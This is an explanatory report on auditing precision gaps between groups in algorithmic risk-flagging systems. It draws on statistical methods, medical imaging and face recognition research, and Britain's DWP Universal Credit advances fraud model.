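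Researchers long estimated discrimination from the unexplained part of a wage gap. As Neumark explains in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, the obvious objection is that analysts measure productivity imperfectly. If the groups differ in some relevant way that the data omit, that difference also ends up in the unexplained part, so the calculation can't show that this part is discrimination.

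Omitted factors need not invalidate the method. Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, show that the overall split remains valid if the unmeasured factors have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same measured characteristics. For instance, ability can rise with education, as long as it rises in the same way for both groups. This is a weaker requirement than having no omitted factors, but it is still an assumption about things nobody measured. IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination* lists untestable assumptions among the method's drawbacks. Fortin and colleagues also caution that even when the split is valid, the results don't generally have a causal interpretation.

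Discrimination can also contribute to the explained part of the gap. If women earn less because they work in lower-paid occupations, occupation explains part of the gap, but employers may have kept women out of the better-paid ones. Fortin and colleagues suggest treating such a result as a reason to study how men and women end up in different occupations. The unexplained part can therefore be larger or smaller than the effect of discrimination, and an analyst can't tell which from the decomposition alone.

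### Why equal averages are not enough

Correspondence studies try to avoid omitted factors. Researchers send employers fictitious applications that are identical except for a name suggesting race or sex, and compare how often each group gets an interview. In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that even this design can produce a false result, because the qualities employers can't see in an application may vary more in one group than in the other.

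Neumark sets out the argument with a simple model. An employer offers an interview if an applicant's expected quality, including the part the CV does not show, is likely to clear a bar. If that unseen part follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the chance of an interview is

Φ( (d + γ) / σ )

where d is how far the CV puts the applicant above the bar, γ is any penalty for race, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Suppose there is no penalty, and σ is 1 for Black applicants and 1.5 for white applicants.

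| CVs used in the study | Black applicants interviewed | White applicants interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (1 unit below the bar) | 16% | 25% |
| Strong (1 unit above the bar) | 84% | 75% |

A study with weak CVs would find discrimination against Black applicants, because an applicant with a weak CV needs unusually good unseen qualities to get an interview, and these are more common among white applicants, whose unseen qualities vary more. A study with strong CVs would find discrimination against white applicants, because only unusually bad unseen qualities would keep an applicant out, and these are also more common in the more varied group. Unequal variation can also hide real discrimination. If the employer in this example subtracted a third of a unit from every Black applicant's score, a study with strong CVs would find that both groups got interviews 75% of the time.

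Neumark proposes varying the quality of the CVs. If an extra year of experience adds the same amount to perceived quality in both groups, it will affect the chance of an interview more strongly in the group whose unseen qualities vary less. The ratio of the two effects shows how much the variation differs, and the researcher can then estimate the penalty. The assumption that experience counts equally may be wrong, but researchers can partly test it by varying several characteristics and checking whether they all give the same ratio.

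One could object that an employer who treats identical CVs differently is discriminating, whatever the reason. Neumark accepts this when the reason is a belief about group averages, since US law forbids employers to assume that one race is less productive. Beliefs about variation should arguably be treated the same way. If so, Heckman and Siegelman's argument limits what a study can show about an employer's motives but does little to excuse the unequal treatment.

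Auditors who compare only group averages may miss a confounder that explains a precision gap. Suppose everyone flagged in group A has two jobs, while half of those flagged in group B have one job and half have three. The average is two in both groups. If flags are correct 72% of the time for people with one job, 70% for those with two and 48% for those with three, then precision is 70% for group A and 60% for group B. The number of jobs explains the whole gap, but an auditor who compared only the averages would rule it out.

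### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Auditors can't stratify by a factor that nobody measured, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be. This is sensitivity analysis. For a factor that is either present or absent, and that has the same effect on precision in both groups,

points accounted for = effect on precision × difference in prevalence among flags

Case type had an effect of 25 points on precision, and its prevalence differed between the groups by 40 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives a gap of 10 points. Other combinations with the same product would give the same gap.

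| Difference in prevalence | Effect on precision needed for a 10-point gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100 points |
| 20% | 50 points |
| 40% | 25 points |
| 80% | 12.5 points |

Neither figure can exceed 100, so neither can be below 10. A factor that is only 5% more common in group B can't account for the gap, however much it affects precision.

The statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used a similar argument in 1959 against the suggestion that an inherited trait caused both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of lung cancer that nonsmokers had. To produce that ratio by itself, a hidden trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could name such a trait.

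Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding turned this reasoning into a single number, the E-value, in 2017. If one group has R times the risk of another, the E-value is R + √(R(R − 1)). In the running example, 40% of flags are wrong in group B and 30% in group A, so R is 1.33 and the E-value is 2. A hidden factor could account for the gap if it were twice as common in group B and doubled the risk of a wrong flag, but a factor weaker in both respects could not. If the auditor counts correct flags instead (70% against 60%), the E-value for the same data is 1.6. For the end of the 95% interval closest to no gap, the E-value is about 1 for both measures, because chance alone could almost account for the difference.

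Paul Rosenbaum's bounds apply to matched pairs. Suppose auditors pair flags from group A with flags from group B that look alike on everything they measured. In 60 pairs only one flag is correct, and in 40 of those it is the one from group A. With no hidden factor and no real difference, the correct flag would come from group A about half the time, so the one-sided p-value for this split is below 0.01. Rosenbaum's method calculates how high the p-value could be if a hidden factor made the odds of coming from group A up to Γ times as high for one flag in a pair as for the other. At worst, the p-value rises to about 0.04 when Γ is 1.2 and 0.07 when Γ is 1.3. So a factor only weakly related to group could undermine the finding, provided that it almost determined which flags were correct.

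None of these calculations shows whether a factor of the required strength is likely. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett (2020) suggest judging this by comparison with factors the analyst has measured. Their method measures a factor's strength by the share of variation it explains. In the running example, case type explains about 13% of the variation in group membership and 5% of the remaining variation in whether flags are correct, and together these are just enough to remove the gap.

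The same comparison works with the simpler formula. Suppose the auditors had never looked at case type, but knew that the share of self-employed people is 20 percentage points higher among group B's flags and that flags on self-employed people are correct 15 points less often. Self-employment then accounts for 3 points of the gap. To account for the other 7, a hidden factor unrelated to self-employment would need both differences to be about one and a half times as large. If self-employment is the strongest factor anyone can think of, the auditors have good reason to doubt that such a hidden factor exists. The comparison is much weaker evidence if they measured self-employment only because it was in the database.

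A hidden confounder should count as an explanation only if someone can name it, describe how it makes flags less reliable, and show that the size of its effect is plausible. Other factors may always be involved, so an agency that says only this has not explained the gap. Suppose the agency suggests language barriers, and a sample of files shows that 30% of the people flagged in group B needed an interpreter, compared with 5% in group A. Needing an interpreter would have to lower precision by 40 points to account for the whole 10-point gap. If the files show a drop of 12 points, language barriers account for 3 points of the gap and leave 7 unexplained.

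Several modest factors can add up to a large one, but only if they don't overlap. People who need interpreters may also have complex files, and the auditors would then count the same wrong flags twice. The same standard applies to critics who believe a hidden factor is masking unfairness in a system with equal precision. Once someone has named a factor, the auditors can investigate its cause. If flags on people who need interpreters are wrong because the agency's interpreters are poor, language accounts for 3 points of the gap, but the agency is responsible for those points.

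## Could the cause lie outside the system?

A precision gap can also come from something the auditors took for granted, such as how investigators decide whether a flag is correct, or how people photograph, scan or type in the information the system reads. The people who apply and the staff who act on flags may also differ from those the developers expected. Any of these could produce the figures in the running example without a fault in the model.

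### Investigators who confirm suspicions too readily

An audit measures how many flags investigators confirm, which may differ from how many are correct. Let p be the true precision, s the share of correct flags that investigators confirm, and e the share of wrong flags that they confirm anyway. Then

recorded precision = p × s + (1 − p) × e

Suppose 60% of flags are correct in each group, and investigators confirm all of them. They also clear every wrong flag in group B but confirm a quarter of the wrong flags in group A, perhaps because a stricter team handles group A's files.

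| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 400 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 240 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| Wrong flags that investigators confirm | 40 of 160 | 0 of 40 |
| Flags recorded as correct | 280 (70%) | 60 (60%) |

The people with the strongest complaint are the 40 in group A whom investigators wrongly found to have broken the rules. The recorded figures, which match the audit's, suggest instead a fault that harms group B.

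The same mistake can hide a gap. Suppose the system flags 100 people in each group, and true precision is 70% in group A and 60% in group B. If investigators wrongly confirm 10 of the 40 wrong flags in group B and none in group A, recorded precision is 70% in both groups. The audit then finds no gap, even though the system's flags are wrong more often in group B.

Investigators who make mistakes equally often in both groups can't create a precision gap, but they can shrink one. If they confirm 90% of correct flags and wrongly confirm 20% of incorrect ones in both groups, a true gap of 10 points is recorded as 7, because the recorded gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between those two rates.

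To distinguish biased labels from a faulty model, the auditors can ask reviewers who don't know anyone's group to re-examine closed files. In the first example, accurate reviewers would overturn one in seven confirmations in group A and none in group B, and the gap would disappear. If the model were at fault and the labels were sound, the gap would remain. The reviewers may need new evidence as well as the old file, because a biased investigator may also have written a one-sided file.

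Auditors can also check whether the people who label cases are equally unsure about each group, but this is a weaker test. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) examined a model that diagnoses disease from chest X-rays and found a gap of 8.7 points between racial groups on a measure that averages precision over many thresholds. Radiologists were about equally uncertain about every group, and the paper concludes that label errors are probably not a major cause. But if radiologists regularly missed a disease in one group without feeling unsure, their uncertainty would still look equal, and this check would not detect the errors.

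### Outcomes known only for some cases

An agency learns whether a flag was correct only if someone follows it up, so its records contain outcomes only for cases that someone acted on. This is called the selective labels problem.

Suppose the system actually flagged 500 people in group A, and 300 of those flags were correct. Caseworkers set aside 100 flags that looked weak, of which only 20 were correct. Investigators checked the other 400 and confirmed 280. In group B, caseworkers passed on all 100 flags, and investigators confirmed 60. The system's precision is 60% in both groups, but the audit again finds 70% for group A and 60% for group B. Because caseworkers set aside weak flags only in group A, people in group B went through investigations that similar people in group A avoided.

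The auditors can test whether selective labels cause the gap by investigating a random sample of the flags that caseworkers set aside. Including the results will close the gap if selective labels are the cause, but not if the model is.

Pfohl and colleagues work out when the recorded cases can represent the rest, assuming the best possible predictor for each group. If selection depends only on the inputs or on group, a given score still means the same thing in every group once the unrecorded cases are included. If selection also depends on the outcome, the predictor can look right in the records while its scores mean different things for different groups in the full population. Auditors can't detect this from the records alone. Caseworkers who read a file before setting it aside come close to selecting on the outcome, because they respond to evidence that the model never had. If caseworkers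 went only by the score, auditors could compare flags with equal scores.

### Labels that measure the wrong thing

Sometimes the label is accurate but stands in for something else. The classic case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed in *Science* in 2019. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) summarise the case in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. The algorithm predicted future health costs as a proxy for medical need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

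An audit that uses the developers' own label can easily miss such a problem. Suppose 70% of flagged patients in each group go on to have high costs, but 85% of flagged Black patients and 70% of flagged white patients are seriously ill. Precision is equal when measured against cost, but 15 points higher for Black patients when measured against illness. Because flagged patients get help, the higher precision suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to be flagged.

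Auditors can check whether people with the same score differ on another measure that is closer to the system's purpose. A model that simply predicted costs badly for one group would also show errors when its predictions were compared with actual costs. A welfare agency may have a similar problem if it records every overpayment as fraud, including those caused by its own mistakes.

### Chest X-rays

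Groups can also differ in how their inputs were produced. Researchers have searched for such causes most persistently in medical imaging and face recognition. They mostly compared error rates or scores rather than precision, but auditors can use the same methods.

Models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays often work better for one sex, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. One suggested cause was that breast tissue leaves the lungs underexposed. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested this on two public collections, NIH and CheXpert, covering about 95,000 patients. They used one image per patient and trained models on men only, women only or equal numbers of both. They then measured how reliably each model scored patients with a disease above patients without it.

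The results were strong evidence against breast tissue as the cause. Cropping out the lower two-fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts, slightly reduced performance for both sexes but did not close the gap. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), models did better on men in the NIH collection and better on women in CheXpert, although anatomy can't differ much between the two collections. When Weng and colleagues tested models trained on each collection on the other, they found a large gap only on NIH images, whichever collection the model was trained on. The gap depended on the test data rather than the model, as an auditor should expect if the cause lies in the inputs or the labels.

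They also found signs that some labels were wrong. Software had extracted the labels from written reports, and it could read "no change from previous" as a healthy result. Performance improved considerably when they chose an image labelled as diseased, where a patient had one, instead of a random image of that patient. They regard this as strong evidence of mislabelling, but it is weaker because this selection also removed healthy scans of people who were ill at other times, and those scans may be harder to classify.

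Weng and colleagues could say only that some unknown feature of each dataset was responsible. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) identified a likely one. The researchers grouped similar images and found that the groups on which a model did best and worst differed in how many patients had chest drains, the tubes used to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The model was treating a drain as a sign of the disease. Among NIH patients with pneumothorax, 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women had drains, which made men's cases easier to spot. In CheXpert, the difference was among patients without pneumothorax (23.0% of men and 14.7% of women), which would have given men more false alarms. This difference between the datasets may be why the gap reversed.

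When Olesen and colleagues balanced the CheXpert test set so that both sexes had the same proportion of drains, the gap was no longer statistically significant. It may not have closed completely, and some of the drain labels came from non-experts. Drains are still a much better explanation than breast tissue, because the drain explanation includes a mechanism and predicts the direction of the gap in each collection.

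The effect of chest drains comes partly from outside the system and partly from inside it. The model didn't determine who had a drain, but the groups' different rates of drains would have affected it less if it had relied on signs in the lungs. Relying on drains is also a problem for patients in every group, since a patient with a drain usually has a diagnosis already.

Research on race has focused on how radiographers take X-rays. Models can identify a patient's recorded race from an X-ray, which radiologists can't do. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that in 2024 William Lotter traced much of this ability to technical settings such as the view, which depends on the beam's direction. The beam usually passes through a standing patient from back to front, but radiographers often reverse it for people too ill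 to stand. Lotter then reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses by setting a separate threshold for each view.

The X-ray view is a plausible cause because it is closely related to what doctors record. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* reports that front-to-back images in the NIH collection had more than three times the odds of a label for consolidation, a filling of the air spaces in the lung. The paper cautions that the view may not cause this difference, since sicker patients tend to get front-to-back images.

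The largest later test suggests that view and hospital explain only part of the gap. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared false positive rates in 117 chest X-ray models. Across all patients, the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates typically differed by 21 percentage points. Within the two hospitals that recorded race, the differences were 12 and 6 points. Chance would produce about 4 and 3 of those points, respectively. Among patients of similar age with the same view at the same hospital, the difference was still significant in 88 of the 117 models.

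Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced the part of the model that turns images into numbers with an untrained network of random weights. The typical gap within hospitals hardly changed (9.3 points, compared with 9.2), so what that part had learned was probably not the main cause. The remaining possible causes include the images, the labels and the use of one threshold for everyone.

A comparison with human readers suggests that the models are partly responsible. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found larger gaps between groups in a model's diagnoses than in those of radiologists. If poor images alone caused the model's gaps, the radiologists should have had similar difficulty.

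In other recent work, Sutariya and Petersen tried to remove the clues to race by cropping images to the area around the lungs. On images from a hospital the model had not trained on, this made race slightly harder to predict (a score of 0.593 instead of 0.623, where 0.5 is guessing) and barely affected diagnosis. The racial gap in diagnostic performance fell from 0.078 to 0.068 there but rose slightly at the original hospital, so this is weak evidence that cropping reduces unequal performance. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system that describes how two sets of X-rays differ. The system also attributed recognition of race to how the images were taken rather than to anatomy. Its top answer was correct only 47% of the time on a benchmark with known differences, so its descriptions can suggest causes to investigate but can't confirm them.

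### Face recognition

A face recognition system scores how alike two photographs are. Such systems tend to make more mistakes with women, both by failing to match photographs of the same woman and by matching photographs of different women. *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (Albiero and Bowyer, 2020) found that missed matches were no longer more common for women once the test photographs showed as much of women's faces as of men's. It suggested a biological cause for false matches, because women's faces seemed inherently more alike than men's.

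Two years later, Bowyer and other colleagues revised that explanation in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta, Albiero et al., 2022), noting that beards and baldness make men look more different from one another. They removed photographs of bald or bearded people, then matched each photograph of a woman with one of a man whose hair covered nearly the same part of the image. The table shows how many standard deviations separated women's and men's average scores for pairs of different people in a system called ArcFace.

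| Photographs | All | Matched on hair | Random subsets of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American, mugshots | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.503 |
| Caucasian, mugshots | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.235 |
| Caucasian, university photographs | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.239 |

The 1,000 random subsets for each row show how much the gap would change from having fewer photographs alone. Chance can't plausibly explain the fall for African Americans. It might explain the fall for the Caucasian mugshots, although a second system showed a much clearer fall on the same photographs (from 0.287 to 0.113). The matching also discarded most of the men. The software labelled 90% of African-American men's photographs as showing facial hair, and in a check it misclassified 68 of 100 clean-shaven ones. Hair therefore looks like a major cause of the gap, but its exact share is uncertain. The gap also remains in ordinary use,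 which includes men with beards.

Lighting seems to matter too. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of photographs of the same woman. Scores were lower for Caucasian than for African-American women, partly because many of the Caucasian women's photographs were overexposed. Balancing brightness reduced the gap by 24% to 58%, depending on the method. The wide range suggests the highest figure partly reflects a favourable choice of photographs.

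These studies made conditions more equal and saw the gap shrink, which suggests the inputs were a cause. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) found the opposite, a gap that emerged when everyone's images were degraded in the same ways. He generated images of 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups. On passport photographs, eight recognition systems performed almost equally well across the groups. On simulated CCTV and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average rate of false matches, while European faces had almost none. Correcting statistically for image quality, age and other attributes removed only about a sixth of the effect of ancestry on the scores.

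In this case everyone faced the same poor conditions, so those conditions can't explain the gap unless they reduce the systems' performance more for some groups. Part of the effect came from the image generator, which made some groups' faces too similar. Using a second generator roughly halved the gap in the strength of evidence that the systems reported. Tests with photographs of real people confirmed the direction of the gap.

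Studies differ on whether worse images widen every gap. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), gaps in false positives narrowed as images got worse, while gaps in missed matches widened. Geradts reset the threshold for each type of image to keep the overall false match rate at one in 1,000. With a fixed threshold, poor images may produce fewer matches of any kind, which would also shrink the gap in false matches. An auditor should therefore test a system with the images and threshold that its operator actually uses.

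### A different population or a different use

Precision can also fall because people's circumstances change while the model stays the same. Suppose the first 50 flags on group B had a precision of 70%, the same as group A's. A large local employer then moved its staff to irregular hours, and precision on the next 50 flags fell to 50% because the system treated varying pay as suspicious. The audit would find 60% overall. A gap that begins on a particular date, when nobody had altered the model, suggests this kind of cause. With so few flags, the evidence would be weak, since the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 1 to 39 percentage points. The methods for splitting a gap by type of shift can then help identify what changed.

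Staff can change the outcome that the system predicts. Suppose a college's system flags 100 students in each group as likely to fail, and 70 in each group would fail without help. Advisers help ten of those 70 students pass in group B and none in group A. Precision is then 70% for group A and 60% for group B, even though group B got better service, because each student who passes with help turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. To check for this, an auditor can look at flagged students who got no help for some unrelated reason, such as an adviser's illness. If precision among them is the same for both groups, the advisers' work explains the gap.

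Finally, the gap may come from how the auditors chose their sample. In the earlier example, precision was 75% for simple cases and 50% for complex ones. Suppose 20% of the agency's flags in each group are complex cases, but the auditors drew group B's files from an office that specialises in complex cases, so 60% of their sample was complex. They would find a precision of 60% for group B when the true figure was 70%. Comparing the sample with the agency's full log of flags would reveal the error. Reweighting the sample to match the log would remove this gap, but not one caused by a fault in the model.

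In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) measured how inaccurate an audit can be when it uses data from the wrong population. They trained a model on Californian data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then audited it with data from each of the other states. They measured the difference between men's and women's flag rates, which requires no labels. The true difference in California was 1 percentage point. Estimates from the other states were off by about 13 points on average, and data from six of them (Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho and Utah) would have led to the wrong verdict.

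That verdict used a limit of 20 points, which Garcia Bourrée and colleagues took from the four-fifths rule. The rule concerns a ratio, so a much smaller difference can break it when flag rates are low, and the count of six may therefore be too low. The researchers propose that operators give auditors a privacy-protected dataset that imitates the operators' cases and decisions. This would solve the problem of the wrong population, but the auditor would have to trust the operator to produce the data honestly.

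Pooling data from several places can cause a similar problem. In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, all the Hispanic patients came from one hospital. Across all patients, 40 of the 117 models had significant racial gaps in how well they ranked patients, but none did within either hospital. They suggest that a gap in pooled data can reflect a difference between hospitals. That is possible, but at one hospital the typical gap was as large as in the pooled data (0.060 against 0.059), so the loss of significance there may be due to the smaller number of patients.

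Software can also filter a sample without anyone noticing. In Geradts's study, a commercial system at its default setting failed to find a face in 22% of the images. It mostly missed small faces in CCTV stills and video. A different setting reduced the failures to 3.3%. An audit at the default setting would have left out many of the hardest cases.

### Who controls an outside cause?

If an agency traces a gap to its investigators, the cause is outside the model but still under the agency's control, because the agency trains the investigators, assigns their files and can review their decisions. Similarly, a hospital can set a separate threshold for each X-ray view, and a police force can choose better cameras or decline to run face recognition on footage too poor for it. Among the causes above, only an unrepresentative audit sample means that the operator isn't responsible for the gap, because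 the gap then doesn't exist among the people the system serves.

Responsibility is less clear when the operator inherits a problem. The health systems that used the cost-based algorithm did not by themselves create unequal access to care. But somebody chose cost as the target, and the health systems used the scores to decide who got help. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that begins after such a choice may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to record who set the objective, which alternatives they considered and why they thought a proxy was adequate. They also want public bodies' contracts to guarantee access to documentation, change logs and independent testing, since an operator without these may be unable to find or correct a fault.

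An operator may be able to limit the harm from a cause it can't control. If another agency's income records are often out of date for people in group B, the welfare agency can't correct them, but it can ask for a recent payslip before it opens an investigation.

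## How have public bodies handled gaps they could not explain?

Two public bodies found gaps whose cause they did not establish, and published part of their evidence. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found that its fraud model flagged older benefit claimants more often than others and was right about them less often, but kept using the model. Amsterdam's city government found that its welfare model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and abandoned it.

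### Britain's model for benefit advances

People claiming Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for a repayable advance to cover bills until their first regular payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. It has used a machine-learning model to look for fraudulent requests since May 2022, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. The model refers the riskiest requests to a caseworker, who decides whether to pay.

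The main evidence is DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), which covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. DWP divided each group's flag rate by that of a comparison group, and did the same for precision, counting a flag as correct if the caseworker refused to pay. It used 95% intervals to test whether each ratio differed from 1, but published only its conclusions. It also applied the four-fifths rule, calling a ratio "notable" if it was below 0.80 or above 1.25.

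| Group (and comparison group) | Referral | Correct referral | DWP's reading | Robust outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent | Inconclusive |
| Aged 25–34 (35–44) | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent | Inconclusive |
| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent | Lower bar |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent | Lower bar |
| Aged 66 and over (35–44) | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent | Lower bar |
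| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent | Inconclusive |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent | Inconclusive |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent | Inconclusive |

Every ratio except the 0.97 was statistically significant. Chance alone would make about one of the 16 comparisons significant, so it can't explain 15 significant results. The figures for people aged 66 and over need caution, because they made only 0.1% of the requests and can claim Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances.

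### Two ratios that move together

DWP treats a result as a sign of a "good" outcome when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. It argues that this suggests the model is flagging a group at a rate in line with how common fraud is in that group.

The figures for couples don't support this. Multiplying the two ratios compares groups by the share of all their requests that the model flagged and caseworkers then refused. For couples, the product is 0.83 × 0.24, or 0.20. The model flagged couples almost as often as single claimants, but caseworkers confirmed only a fifth as much fraud among them. Precision would have been equal if the model had flagged each group in proportion to its fraud and caught the same share of fraud in each. Non-UK nationals come closest to that pattern, with 2.27 times the flags and 2.20 times the refusals. DWP called the result for couples good and the result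 for non-UK nationals inconsistent.

Agreement between the ratios doesn't show a double standard either, because couples' flags may include few strong cases. But in the earlier example with base rates of 30% and 20%, the two ratios were 0.77 and 0.86, and DWP's rule would have passed the system even though it was flagging the second group on weaker grounds.

Couples' requests may also have been wrongly flagged more often than single claimants'. DWP published ratios without the underlying precision, but this would be true if more than about 21% of flags on single claimants were correct. If 50% were correct, a couple's request would be about one and a half times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a single claimant's.

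There is much stronger evidence that the model applied a lower bar to older claimants. It flagged them more often and was right less often, and both differences were significant. Whatever the underlying precision, requests from people aged 55 to 65 were wrongly flagged at least 2.8 times as often as those from people aged 35 to 44. DWP notes that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may resemble genuine ones from a particular group. That could explain why the model flags older people's requests more often, but the genuine claimants it flags still get the extra check.

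The National Audit Office concluded that older claimants and non-UK nationals were both "over-referred". The conclusion about older claimants is well supported, but the one about non-UK nationals goes further than the ratios justify, because flags on non-UK nationals were correct about as often as flags on UK nationals. Non-UK nationals were still more than twice as likely to face a needless check. This is a serious complaint about how often wrong flags occur, rather than about precision.

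### What the published figures leave open

If DWP calculated its confidence intervals in the usual way for ratios, a significant result of 0.86 could have an interval as wide as 0.74 to just under 1. The precision gap for people aged 45 to 54 is therefore probably real, but it could be very small or quite large.

DWP calls the precision for non-UK nationals "equivalent" to that for UK nationals, although it tested only whether the two differed. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), DWP's most senior official, told MPs that caseworkers had refused about 7,000 flagged requests in three years. As a rough check, if a third of those refusals fell in 2024–25 and each nationality group accounted for at least a tenth of them, the interval around 0.97 would be no wider than about 0.85 to 1.11. That would rule out a very large precision gap but not a moderate one.

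The labels are a bigger problem. DWP mixes the model's referrals with requests the model rated low-risk, and doesn't tell caseworkers which are which. This is a good safeguard against caseworkers deferring to the model, but they could still treat groups differently. If they wrongly refused more of the genuine requests from non-UK nationals, the recorded figures could hide a real precision gap.

DWP could use the low-risk requests to estimate, for each group, how much fraud the model misses and how often it flags genuine claimants, but it published no such breakdown. It used the sample to report that the model was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. DWP describes the sample as half flagged and half unflagged requests. The sample's fraud rate would then be at least half the model's precision, so the ratio of precision to that rate could not be much above 2. DWP may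 have weighted the sample to represent all requests, but its description doesn't mention weights.

The assessment covers only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects. DWP requires at least 70% of claimants to have answered its optional equality questions, and too few of those flagged had done so, so it can't say whether the model treats ethnic groups differently. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

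### DWP's case for carrying on

DWP concluded that there was minimal concern of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. A person makes every decision. A claimant whose request is refused can apply again, and the refusal doesn't end their underlying Universal Credit claim. Flagged requests that caseworkers approved had a median delay of one day, the same as requests caught by DWP's other fraud checks. DWP argues that without such targeting it would have to demand more evidence from everyone. This comparison is realistic, since DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, says the previous process required all claimants to attend an appointment before receiving an advance.

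These are good reasons to think that a typical wrong flag does limited harm, but weaker reasons to accept some groups being wrongly flagged more often. Some people could have waited much longer than the median delay of one day, and DWP did not report delays by age or nationality. It also measured delays only for requests that caseworkers approved, so the figure leaves out anyone wrongly refused. The National Audit Office also reported in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, a summary of its findings, that the over-referred groups were more likely to have to find and supply extra evidence.

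Schofield put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years and said DWP's wider controls had prevented much more fraud. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that this "raises questions about the proportionality" of the tool.

DWP's remedy was to retrain the model, although it had published no explanation for the gap. Retraining on newer cases could help if fraudsters had changed their methods since DWP built the model. But the model learns from the outcomes of past requests. If caseworkers refuse some groups too readily, a new model will learn to flag those groups too readily, and the wrongly refused requests will again count as correct flags. Retraining would also do little if the model lacks an input that separates older claimants' genuine requests from fraudulent ones.

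### Earlier warnings and later scrutiny

Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier internal DWP analysis, from February 2024, which the Public Law Project obtained under freedom of information law. The analysis found significant differences in both referrals and outcomes for every characteristic examined: age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP concluded then, too, that there were "no immediate concerns" of unfair treatment. By 2025 the difference in outcomes by nationality was no longer significant. Because DWP redacted the details of the earlier analysis, outsiders can't tell whether the gap had narrowed or the later test was less sensitive.

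*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, calls for a halt to any tool with unexplained bias. This is too broad as a general rule, because almost any system will show some unexplained gap if someone tests enough groups and measures. The group's complaint about secrecy is stronger, because Trendall reports that DWP withheld 17 fields of the model's transparency record, including how much data is involved and how DWP collects and processes it.

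In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of European citizens in Britain after Brexit, closed an inquiry into the model. The IMA wrote in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it was assured, based on classified information, that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". It also considered DWP's fairness assessment and work by other public bodies, and concluded that citizens of the EU and its partner states were not at increased risk of disadvantage.

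The conclusion may be right, since the 2.27 ratio covers all non-UK nationals and the figure for Europeans could be lower. But the fact that nationality isn't an input is weak evidence for it, because other inputs can together indicate nationality. The phrase "or similar" suggests that IMA considered obvious substitutes, but it doesn't show that anyone tested the inputs in combination.

Trendall reported in April 2026 that details of the retraining would appear in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. In July, DWP wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about the assessment in its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). In October, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security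 Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures and stated that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The advances model refers requests to caseworkers before payment, so the answer seems to depend on what counts as an investigation.

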